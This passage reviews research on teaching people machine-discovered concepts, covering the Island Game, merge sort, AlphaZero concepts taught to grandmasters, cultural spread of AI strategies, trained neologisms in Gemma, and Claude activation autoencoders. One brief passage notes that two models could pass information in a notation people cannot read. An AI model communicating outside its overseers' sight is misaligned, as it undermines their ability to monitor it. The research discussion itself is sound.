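The main results come from 58 people recruited online, in two groups of 29. Both groups practised on example positions and learned which of two moves was correct. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures that the researchers had adapted from the program's rules. These explanations were fixed, unlike those a language model can write for each user. Before the lessons, the groups had similar scores on positions that take two or three moves to win.

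The two-move rule gives a player who understands it an obvious advantage, because an opponent with no pair cannot win on the next turn and can block only one of the player's two pairs. The three-move rule requires players to plan a forced block and then set up this same position. None of the participants who wrote about their strategy for the three-move positions described it fully and accurately.

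These results are fairly weak evidence that an explanation can make people worse at a task. The researchers analysed only people whose initial scores were close to average, and a second group of nine students was too small to confirm the finding. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, though many of the adults may already have played too well to improve.

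### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues (2020) proposed a "cognitive window" to explain why only the two-move rule helped. This window is a range of complexity in which a machine's rule can be useful to people. The rule must be short enough to learn and must save the learner some work.

The first limit concerns the number of possible rules a learner might have to consider. The program writes its rules as a series of clauses, each of which is a single logical statement. The researchers estimate the number of possible rules with n clauses as

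mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic actions and conditions that can fill a template, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32.

From participants' written descriptions, the researchers judged that the online group could learn about two clauses and the students about four. That gives 32² = 1,024 possible rules for the online group and 32⁴, or about a million, for the students. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion possible rules. The researchers predict that a rule beyond the limit will do harm, because people learn only parts of it and then make mistakes trying to use them.

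The second limit is on the work of applying a rule. The researchers add up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each stage and compare the total with that of a basic solution that needs no extra concepts. The one-move rule doesn't reduce this total, because it is only an instruction to look for a winning move. The two-move rule has a lower total than the basic solution because players can count pairs instead of imagining every reply their opponent could make.

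The theory fits the three results, but the experiment does not test it independently, because the researchers estimated the limit of two to four clauses from the same participants whose results it was meant to explain. The longest rule also applied to the hardest positions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a rule's length from the effect of the task's difficulty. Nobody has shown that people learn by searching through possible rules in the way the formula assumes.

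The limit also depends on which concepts the learner already has. Without the concept of a pair, the two-move rule would have to describe the opponent's possible replies and would be harder to apply. Designers may therefore explain a complicated rule better by first teaching a useful concept than by shortening the rule.

### Merging before sorting

In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with a task that has a natural first stage. Participants had to arrange fruits by weight using a balance that compared two at a time.

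The first stage was merging, which combines two rows that are already in order. A person compares the lightest remaining fruit in each row, takes the lighter of the two and repeats this until one row is empty. An efficient method called merge sort uses merging repeatedly, first to turn single fruits into ordered pairs and then pairs into longer rows.

A logic-learning program worked out rules for merging and for sorting. Without merging as a building block, its sorting rule had five clauses and used six named actions or conditions. With merging, sorting needed only three clauses, although there were now eight names to choose from. The researchers compare the number of possibilities roughly as follows:

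8³ = 512, compared with 6⁵ = 7,776

This is one of the few attempts to calculate how much an intermediate stage shrinks the next step. The staged route has more to learn overall, with six clauses compared to five on the direct route, because the rule for merging has three clauses of its own. But no single step on the staged route involves more than three clauses.

The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average. About half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Within each group, about half saw explanations of merging that came from the program's rules. Nobody saw explanations of sorting, and everyone took the sorting test last.

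The test had eight problems with six to ten fruits each. The score measured how closely a person's order matched the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. Someone who put the heaviest of six fruits in third place and got the rest in order would score 0.66.

People who had learned merging first scored significantly higher on the sorting test. The explanations did not significantly change scores for merging or sorting, or the effect of the order. Ai and colleagues (2022) suggest that the explanation of merging fell outside the cognitive window because it didn't save people any work. Most people can probably merge two rows sensibly once they have seen a few examples.

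The effect of order could also be explained by how recently each group had practised sorting. The groups that learned merging first practised sorting just before the sorting test, while the others had lessons and a test on merging in between. As in the experiment with bugs, a short final round of practice for everyone would have made the comparison fairer.

The researchers also matched people's sequences of fruit comparisons to 24 versions of known sorting methods. Among the 20 people who had learned merging first without explanations, two used merge sort at least once during practice and nine did on the test. These counts overstate the increase because the test had twice as many problems, which gave people twice as many chances to use merge sort. As a share of all problems, its use rose from 2.5% to 10%.

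With explanations, people who had learned merging first used a different method, quick sort, more often. Quick sort divides the fruits into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen one. The share of problems they solved this way rose from 17.5% to 23.8%, and they scored higher on those problems than on others. The researchers think the explanations taught people to avoid unnecessary comparisons. But the researchers tested several methods in each group and highlighted the most striking changes, so some of these may be due to chance.

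### When the exceptions should arrive

People who have learned to merge can keep doing it when they sort, so they have nothing to unlearn. People who have learned to classify bugs by their wings can keep that rule for most bugs, but they have to stop looking only at the wings. The compression theory implies that a simple first stage helps only if learners see exceptions before they stop attending to the features that distinguish those exceptions.

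This is an inference from the theory, because the researchers never varied the length of the first stage, which was always 48 bugs in the simple-first group. The experiment with earlier training suggests there is no strict deadline, since people who had classified about 240 bugs by a single feature still did very well when exceptions were then introduced gradually. But the new bugs also looked different from the earlier ones, which may have prompted people to look at all the features again.

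It is also unclear whether exceptions have to be introduced gradually. *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (2026) reports that 200 people learned a visual task better when its difficulty rose step by step than when it stayed the same or varied at random. But Heffernan and colleagues withheld exceptions for one block and then introduced them without a gradual build-up, which also helped. Researchers could show different groups 0, 48, 96 or 192 bugs that follow the rule, then introduce exceptions either gradually or suddenly. Each group would need the same total number of exceptions and the same final block before the test.

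Teachers of reading must decide when to introduce exception words such as "said", which does not rhyme with "paid". Children taught with the Initial Teaching Alphabet did not meet such spellings until they changed over to books in standard spelling. Ordinary phonics courses, which teach the links between letters and sounds, introduce them much sooner. *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom* (Ungerer, Rastle and Armstrong, 2026) compared three widely used courses, which introduce the first exception words in week 4 of 27, week 7 of 37 and week 8 of 18.

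Laboratory results suggest that the exceptions would be easier to learn if they were taught later. But about half of the 100 most common English words don't follow the usual links between letters and sounds, and children can read very few natural sentences without them. Ungerer and colleagues therefore think the right time to teach them depends on how soon children need to move from single words to real texts, a question researchers have not settled.

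The laboratory results may not apply to young children. In *Category learning in adults but not children benefits from delayed introduction* (Song, Printzlau and colleagues, 2026), adults learned exceptions better when these came late. Children aged seven to nine did not benefit as a group, and only the older ones showed a similar advantage. The researchers suggest that the brain pathways for learning exceptions mature later than those for learning rules. Rubruck and colleagues propose instead that adults have more to unlearn because they compress information more. Either way, an order that works for adults could be wrong for five-year-olds learning to read.

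## Machine strategies learned by chess grandmasters and lay players

The program behind the Island Game wrote its rules as logical statements, which researchers could turn into words and pictures. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores what it has learned as numbers in a neural network, so anyone who wants to teach its ideas to people has to find them first.

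Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, kept those that seemed both new and learnable, and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They describe this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint.

### Finding a concept that has no name

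Schut (2025) explains in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* that AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who is likely to win. The search then tries out moves and replies, going deeper into the lines that look promising. It records the line AlphaZero prefers and others it rated lower.

Schut and colleagues used this record to look for the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If a concept underlies the plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the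 rejected lines.

Inside the network, each position becomes a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the last main block. A concept vector is a list of weights of the same length, and represents a direction in the network's activity that researchers take to stand for one concept. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the vector v, the researchers solve this problem:

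minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

Here d is the number of weights, z⁺(t) is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is its activity at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. The first line of the problem makes the vector sparse (most of its weights are zero) so that it contains as little irrelevant information as possible. The second requires the concept to score at least as high on the preferred line as on every rejected one.

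Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution in which every weight is zero, so a working version needs an extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the scores. Suppose that the gap is 1 and that the network describes each position with only three numbers:

| Moves into the line | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

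The smallest weights that work are (0.5, 0, 0). With these weights, the preferred line scores 1.5 and 2, and the rejected line scores 0.5 and 1. The second and third weights are zero because the first number is enough to tell the lines apart.

For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. The method still assumes that a single direction can represent a concept and a single concept can explain a plan, though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that neither is always true.

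Many of the vectors found this way may represent ideas that chess players already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human concepts from the network's activity, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. To find less familiar concepts, Schut and colleagues chose positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the other. Disagreements between the two versions are therefore likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

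The researchers also concentrated on late layers of the network. In a different chess network, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50–65% from deeper ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025). The deeper layers may contain less familiar concepts, or they may encode familiar ones in a way that is harder to read.

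### Two filters for choosing what to teach

Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line fits the concept vector, and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through its training. It could play chess but chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.

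The student then practised matching AlphaZero's moves on the training positions. If it also matched them more often on the test positions, it had learned something that applied beyond the examples. Because any lesson from a stronger player might help, the researchers compared it with a student that had practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts with reported results, the students given concept examples improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

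This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the requirement that the student begin with less than 20% agreement, and don't say how many concepts failed because the student did not improve. AlphaZero may therefore have already learned some of the rejected concepts early in training, rather than those concepts being hard to teach.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from each into AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the network's activity covered. In the last main block, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. At the input, AlphaZero's positions covered 728 directions and the human ones 730, so AlphaZero's positions were no more varied to begin with. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain some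 patterns missing from human play, though a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept.

For each concept vector, the researchers then took the k main directions from each set of games and measured how accurately they could rebuild the vector from them. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100 directions from human games leave an error of 0.6 and 100 from AlphaZero's games leave 0.5, the score is 0.1. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

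Novelty is the filter that concerns distance, because it selects concepts outside human play. But it measures that distance in AlphaZero's network rather than in what players know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games. The filter also accepts any positive score, so a concept just outside human play passes as easily as one far outside it.

The teachability filter tests whether a learner can take the step to a new concept, but the learner is an earlier version of the teacher. It has the same structure, can repeat the examples dozens of times, and has learned nothing from chess books. A grandmaster starts from different knowledge and habits, so neither filter can predict how large the step will be for a person.

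### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation in words and no label to show which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

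| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's figure. The article also reports that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles. This seems to count the first set twice, so each grandmaster probably worked on 24 to 32 different positions.

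Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. All 13 concepts had passed both filters, yet the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move a quarter of the time without any teaching, which shows that the filters don't measure what people know.

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, often by improving the position of one's pieces. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then brings it back to e3.

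The detour seems to waste a move, but the pawn on h6 leaves the black king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White still stands better with the pawn on h6, but would be lost without it.

Another puzzle for this concept involves a quiet queen move to d2. It prepares for White to sacrifice a pawn on b4, close to its own king, to open the position. The grandmaster missed this too and, after seeing the solution, called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

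Strong players are familiar with each part of these plans, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing material for an advantage. Schut and colleagues think the plans are new in how AlphaZero combines the parts and when it uses them. They admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common, so the learner had to find a connection that the teachers could not fully put into words.

To describe the concept better, the researchers calculated how its vector relates to those of named human concepts. It was linked to "space", the area of the board a player controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links could also help a designer decide which familiar concepts to teach first. But they only show how the machine concept relates to human ones, so a player who understands space and recapturing may still not find the move to g5.

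After the lesson, scores on three of the other five concepts stayed the same and scores on two fell. The queen's move to c1 illustrates how a lesson could fail. A player can study that line and see why it works, but in a new puzzle the player must judge whether this is another position in which to stop attacking and regroup. In most positions, continuing the attack may well be right. Like the wing rule in the bug experiment, the usual principles of chess work often enough that a player has little reason to look for exceptions, and four examples may show that an exception exists without showing where it applies.

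The drops in score don't show that the lessons did harm. Each phase had about four puzzles per concept, so one harder puzzle could lower a player's score even if the player had not become worse. Schut and colleagues also mention that the grandmasters may have overthought some puzzles.

### How strong is the chess evidence?

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (the likely size of the chance variation in that average) of 0.12, which appears to be a mistake. With eight gains, two losses and a total improvement of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 implied by the published figure. Counting gains and losses while ignoring their sizes gives even weaker evidence. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight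 to two would occur about one time in nine.

The researchers gave the grandmasters new puzzles after the lesson to test whether they could apply what they had learned. Puzzles were assigned to the two phases at random, but with so few of them, one set could easily have been harder by chance. The grandmaster who improved most had solved none of the first 12, and a score that low is likely to rise on a second test even without a lesson.

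The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level already search for such moves and are less easily influenced. They controlled for a similar problem with the networks by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A grandmaster could likewise study random positions, or take a final test that included both concepts from the lesson and equally surprising new ones. If scores rose equally on both, the grandmaster would have learned to expect surprising moves rather than to use a particular concept.

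The journal version adds neither comparison and calls the experiment a proof of concept. The experiment shows that world-class players could make sense of AlphaZero's plans and sometimes find similar moves in new positions, but not that they became stronger players, because the test measured agreement with AlphaZero and nobody tested them again weeks later.

We also can't tell from the experiment how large a step the grandmasters took or whether smaller ones would have worked better, because all of them had the same kind of lesson and no two studied the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that future learners could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which would bring the lesson closer to a dialogue.

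### A strategy that starts with losses

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people could learn a machine's strategy and pass it on. Their experiment was much larger, with 1,155 people recruited online, and had a control group.

Participants moved through a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Each link added or subtracted points, from a loss of 50 to a gain of 400, and participants had ten moves to collect as many points as they could. They saw only the links that led from their current position. They could reach the best links, worth 400 points, only by first accepting three losses.

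| Points after | Avoiding losses | Accepting three losses first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 600 | −150 |
| 6 moves | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 moves | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 moves | 2,000 | 2,650 |

These are the best possible totals for each strategy, and the exact scores varied between networks. A player who accepts the losses is behind until the seventh move, so someone who gives up early never sees the benefit.

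The machine player was a small neural network trained by trial and error. It practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, and first settled on avoiding losses, then found the better strategy. People in the first generation had the same amount of time but could practise on only six networks. They also avoided losses, and their odds of taking a path with three losses were about 30% of the odds under random choice.

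The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines. The other 15 contained only people.

From the second generation on, participants practised on two networks and then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation. They chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, copied them and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks, and their solutions, without any explanations, became the examples for the next generation.

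Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of these populations kept the strategy through every later generation, after the machines were gone, and the other six lost it.

The strategy counted as present if the best player in a generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so a population could preserve it even if most people never learned it. In an earlier version of the study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 39.8% of participants in the mixed populations described the strategy in writing after watching a demonstrator, compared with 1.9% in the human-only ones. These figures cover only the generations that could learn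 from others. Hardly any participants in either kind of population mentioned the strategy before watching. Some people may have used it without describing it, but the figures suggest that many failed to learn it.

The benefit also shrank over time. In the first generation after the machines, people in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in human-only ones. Three generations later, the difference was 229 points.

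The strategy survived partly because people chose good players to learn from. About 87% of participants learned from the highest scorer they could see, and in the first generation to have a choice, 90% of those in mixed populations picked a machine. If each of eight learners has a 40% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%, so a group can preserve a strategy that most of its members do not learn. The real populations lost the strategy more often than this calculation implies, perhaps because learners in the same population often copied the same poor demonstration or never saw the one player who had succeeded.

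*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports an earlier experiment with an algorithm whose habits differed from people's. The algorithm improved performance for a while, but later generations lost the gain. People also seemed to copy the algorithm less often than they copied other people who had done about as well.

### Hard to discover and hard to learn

Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish between how hard a strategy is to discover and how hard it is to transmit, meaning to learn from someone else and pass on. In their pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, so machines had little to add. When a strategy required a long, exact sequence of moves, people could neither learn it reliably nor pass it on.

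The strategy in the main experiment was very hard to discover but fairly easy to learn. The player takes the three losses first, then moves back and forth between the points with the largest gains. One participant who avoided losses explained that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all". That person already understood losses, gains and moves. The obstacle was a habit of avoiding losses, and seeing someone else earn more could be enough to overcome it.

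A machine concept can therefore be close to what people already know even if they would be unlikely to discover it themselves. Move 37 surprised expert Go players, which shows that the move was hard to discover but not how hard the idea behind it would be to teach. The simple measure of curriculum distance, which counts what the learner is missing, describes only how hard a concept is to learn.

The two chess filters roughly correspond to this distinction. The novelty filter keeps concepts that are absent from human games, a sign that people have trouble discovering them, and the teachability filter keeps concepts that a learner can pick up from examples. If the novelty score predicted how hard a concept is to teach, grandmasters should have improved least on the concepts with the highest scores. The journal article does not report this comparison, and 13 concepts would be too few to settle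 the question.

Brinkmann and colleagues add a third condition, that people must be able to recognise that the strategy works. Their participants could compare the average scores of the five players they chose from, and the grandmasters could trust AlphaZero because it is stronger than any person. People learning a concept from a medical or language model may have no such score, and could then ignore a useful concept or adopt a misleading one.

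### What the simulation adds

An experiment with people can test only a few strategies, so Brinkmann and colleagues built a simulation in which they could separately vary how hard a strategy was to discover and how hard it was to pass on. The simulation had 20 generations of 20 agents that could learn either a simple strategy or a better one. Each human-like agent made ten attempts to find a strategy, and 1% of those attempts were aimed at the better one. They added five machine agents to the first generation and gave them between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, with up to half of those attempts aimed at the better strategy.

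Suppose that an attempt aimed at the better strategy succeeds one time in 1,000. An agent who makes K attempts, with a share q aimed at that strategy, then finds it with a probability of

1 − (1 − q × 0.001)ᴷ

A human-like agent has about a 0.01% chance of finding the better strategy. The chance that at least one of 400 such agents, spread over 20 generations, finds it is only about 4%. A machine agent with 1,000 attempts, half of them aimed at the better strategy, has a 39% chance, and the chance that at least one of five such machines succeeds is about 92%.

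In the simulation, machines with more attempts and less bias could introduce strategies that the human-like agents would almost never have found. These strategies helped only if the agents could also learn them from one another. When the better strategies were hard to pass on, they failed to spread or soon disappeared, however good the machines were at finding them. The same happened when agents could not tell which of their predecessors had done well.

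The simulation clarifies the argument's logic but adds no evidence about people. Its agents have a fixed probability of learning a strategy completely and otherwise fail, and they always use the better strategy once they have learned it. Real learners may understand only half of a strategy or return to an old habit. Because the agents cannot learn part of a strategy first, the simulation cannot show whether intermediate stages would make a difficult strategy easier to pass on.

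The experiment with people doesn't answer this question either, because everyone saw the whole strategy at once. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which avoiding losses would have scored higher than seeking them, so participants never had to learn when the machine's strategy was the wrong choice. That may be the hardest part of learning a concept from AlphaZero. The strategy's survival over five generations shows that people could pass it on quickly, but each person's session lasted only about 14 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone remembered it for long.

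A small change to the task would make it a test of step size. One group could start with networks where a single loss leads to the largest gains, then practise with two losses, and then three. Another group could practise only with three. Both groups would need the same number of demonstrations and the same final test, which should include some networks where accepting losses isn't the best strategy. The staged group might find it easier to accept the first loss, but it might also learn to expect the reward too soon and give up after the second loss.

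## New words and conversations for explaining machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans had examples but no names for the ideas behind them. Two players who wanted to discuss one of these ideas would have to repeat a loose description or point to the same puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should invent a word, which they call a neologism, for each such concept, as chess players did for forks and pins.

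### Why a concept might need its own name

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone could perhaps describe any machine concept in ordinary language, but they worry that the description would be too long to use. They ask readers to imagine having no word for "house" and having to explain what one is at every mention. Their argument is milder than the paper's title, which says that we can't understand AI with the words we have.

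Naming a concept shortens conversations about it. For example, if a description takes 60 words and a conversation refers to the concept 20 times, repeating the description takes 1,200 words. Defining a one-word name once and using it 20 times takes 80. A name also makes it easier to build other ideas on the concept. In the Island Game, the rule for winning in two moves was short only because players already had the concept of a pair.

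A useful word is neither too detailed nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues think a full record of a network's calculations is also too detailed. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to help anyone predict its next move.

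A name lets people refer to a concept they still have to learn. Hewitt and colleagues add that a successful new word must name something within the learner's zone of proximal development. They offer no way to check this in advance, so the advice has the same weakness as Krashen's "i + 1".

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models get larger. Hewitt and colleagues reply that it should widen, because machines will increasingly do things people cannot. But greater ability doesn't always require less familiar concepts. For example, strong players knew every part of AlphaZero's plans and had trouble only with how the parts were combined.

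### Training one new word

Before a language model processes a word, it looks up a list of numbers for that word, called its embedding. Researchers can therefore add a word to a model's vocabulary by adding one more list. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, they followed four steps:

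1. Add a new word and give it the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate".
2. Take ordinary questions and add a request for an answer of the new kind.
3. Pair each question with a one-sentence answer and with the kind of long answer Gemma usually gives.
4. Adjust the numbers for the new word until Gemma favours the one-sentence answers.

In the simplest version, the last step looks for the embedding e that maximises

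average of log p(y⁺ | x, e)

Here x is a question that contains the new word, y⁺ is the one-sentence answer, and p is the probability Gemma gives to that answer. The researchers got better results when they also rewarded a larger gap between the probabilities of the one-sentence answer and the usual answer. The rest of the model stays frozen, so Gemma behaves exactly as before when a user leaves out the new word.

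In an experiment in the earlier position paper, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guesses would find it within ten tries 69% of the time, because 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of having found the number was only about 20%. A new word for varied answers greatly raised that chance.

In the second paper, the researchers trained words for seven properties, each on 2,100 examples. They also asked Gemma what each word meant. Sometimes they asked for synonyms, and sometimes they asked twelve open questions and had a larger model, Gemini, summarise the replies as an instruction. They tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the new word.

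The percentages in the table show how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each request closed. In the test of long answers, for instance, Gemma's usual answers had 778 words and the examples had 1,512. The new word closed 36% of that gap, so answers with it had about 1,040 words.

| Property | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
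|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses to answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
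| Wrong | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words controlled Gemma well for every property except longer-than-usual answers. But people already have words for all seven properties, and for five more complicated ones that the researchers took from an existing benchmark. For one of these, about islands, Gemma's answers scored 1.89 out of 2 with the new word and 1.92 with a plain English description of the concept. A new word seems to add little when people can describe what they want.

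One experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this property but probably can't recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. When the goal was short answers, the examples worked better than the new word, at 92% against 74%. New words may therefore be most useful for properties that a few examples don't make clear.

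### Synonyms that only models share

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of their new word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". This looked like a mistake, but they tested it by asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its recipe for tiramisu included the instructions "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the median answer from 37 sentences to 4 in a version of Gemini that had not been trained on the new word.

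Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on models.

Some of Gemma's other synonyms seem to describe the new word's starting point at least as much as what it was trained to mean. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The starting words don't explain "lack", which isn't a synonym of either one.

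A long description can also do well on the test and still mislead a human reader, because the test scores it by its effect on the model. In its description of the word for wrong answers, Gemini told Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, among other things. This description closed 127% of the gap, so the answers were even more wrong than the training examples. Nonsense is wrong, but a person who read the description would not expect the ordinary incorrect answers that the word was meant to produce.

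None of these experiments measured human learning. A user could learn within a minute that "lack" shortens answers without understanding the concept behind it. The word may even make the concept harder to understand, because its familiar meaning can interfere with the new one, as happens with the equals sign in algebra.

The position paper includes one attempt to learn something from a model. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote in an effusive style with rich language. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe on grounds of safety. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2.

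The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards by reading what the new word produced. They could then put it in ordinary words, such as "effusive", which suggests that a neologism can sometimes help people find a description and need not replace one. They did not test whether other people could use the word to predict Gemma's scores.

### Translating a model's activity into English

A rival view is that people already have the words they need, and researchers should find better ways to translate machine concepts into them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this for Anthropic's Claude models.

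At each word, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The other sees only the English and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both copies for a close match, which the researchers measure as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

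A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. The Claude versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained the copies on summaries written by another Claude model and added a penalty to keep the text readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the rebuilt activations improved. Two models can therefore pass information to each other in a notation that people can't read.

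In the final versions, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. This supports the rival view, but nobody knows what the missing 20–40% contains. The score measures how well a second model can use the text, and a person might get much less from it.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language can help explain its behavior without requiring readers to learn a new concept. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the translation referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the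 answer in its original language.

The translations also contain many false statements. For example, when Claude read a text about Korean historical records, the translation named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, while the writing got worse.

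Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, advises readers to look for themes and confirm them by other methods. This advice is harder to follow for someone learning an unfamiliar concept. A reader can check a claim about the input against the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. A learner may also be unable to tell an unfamiliar idea from an invented one.

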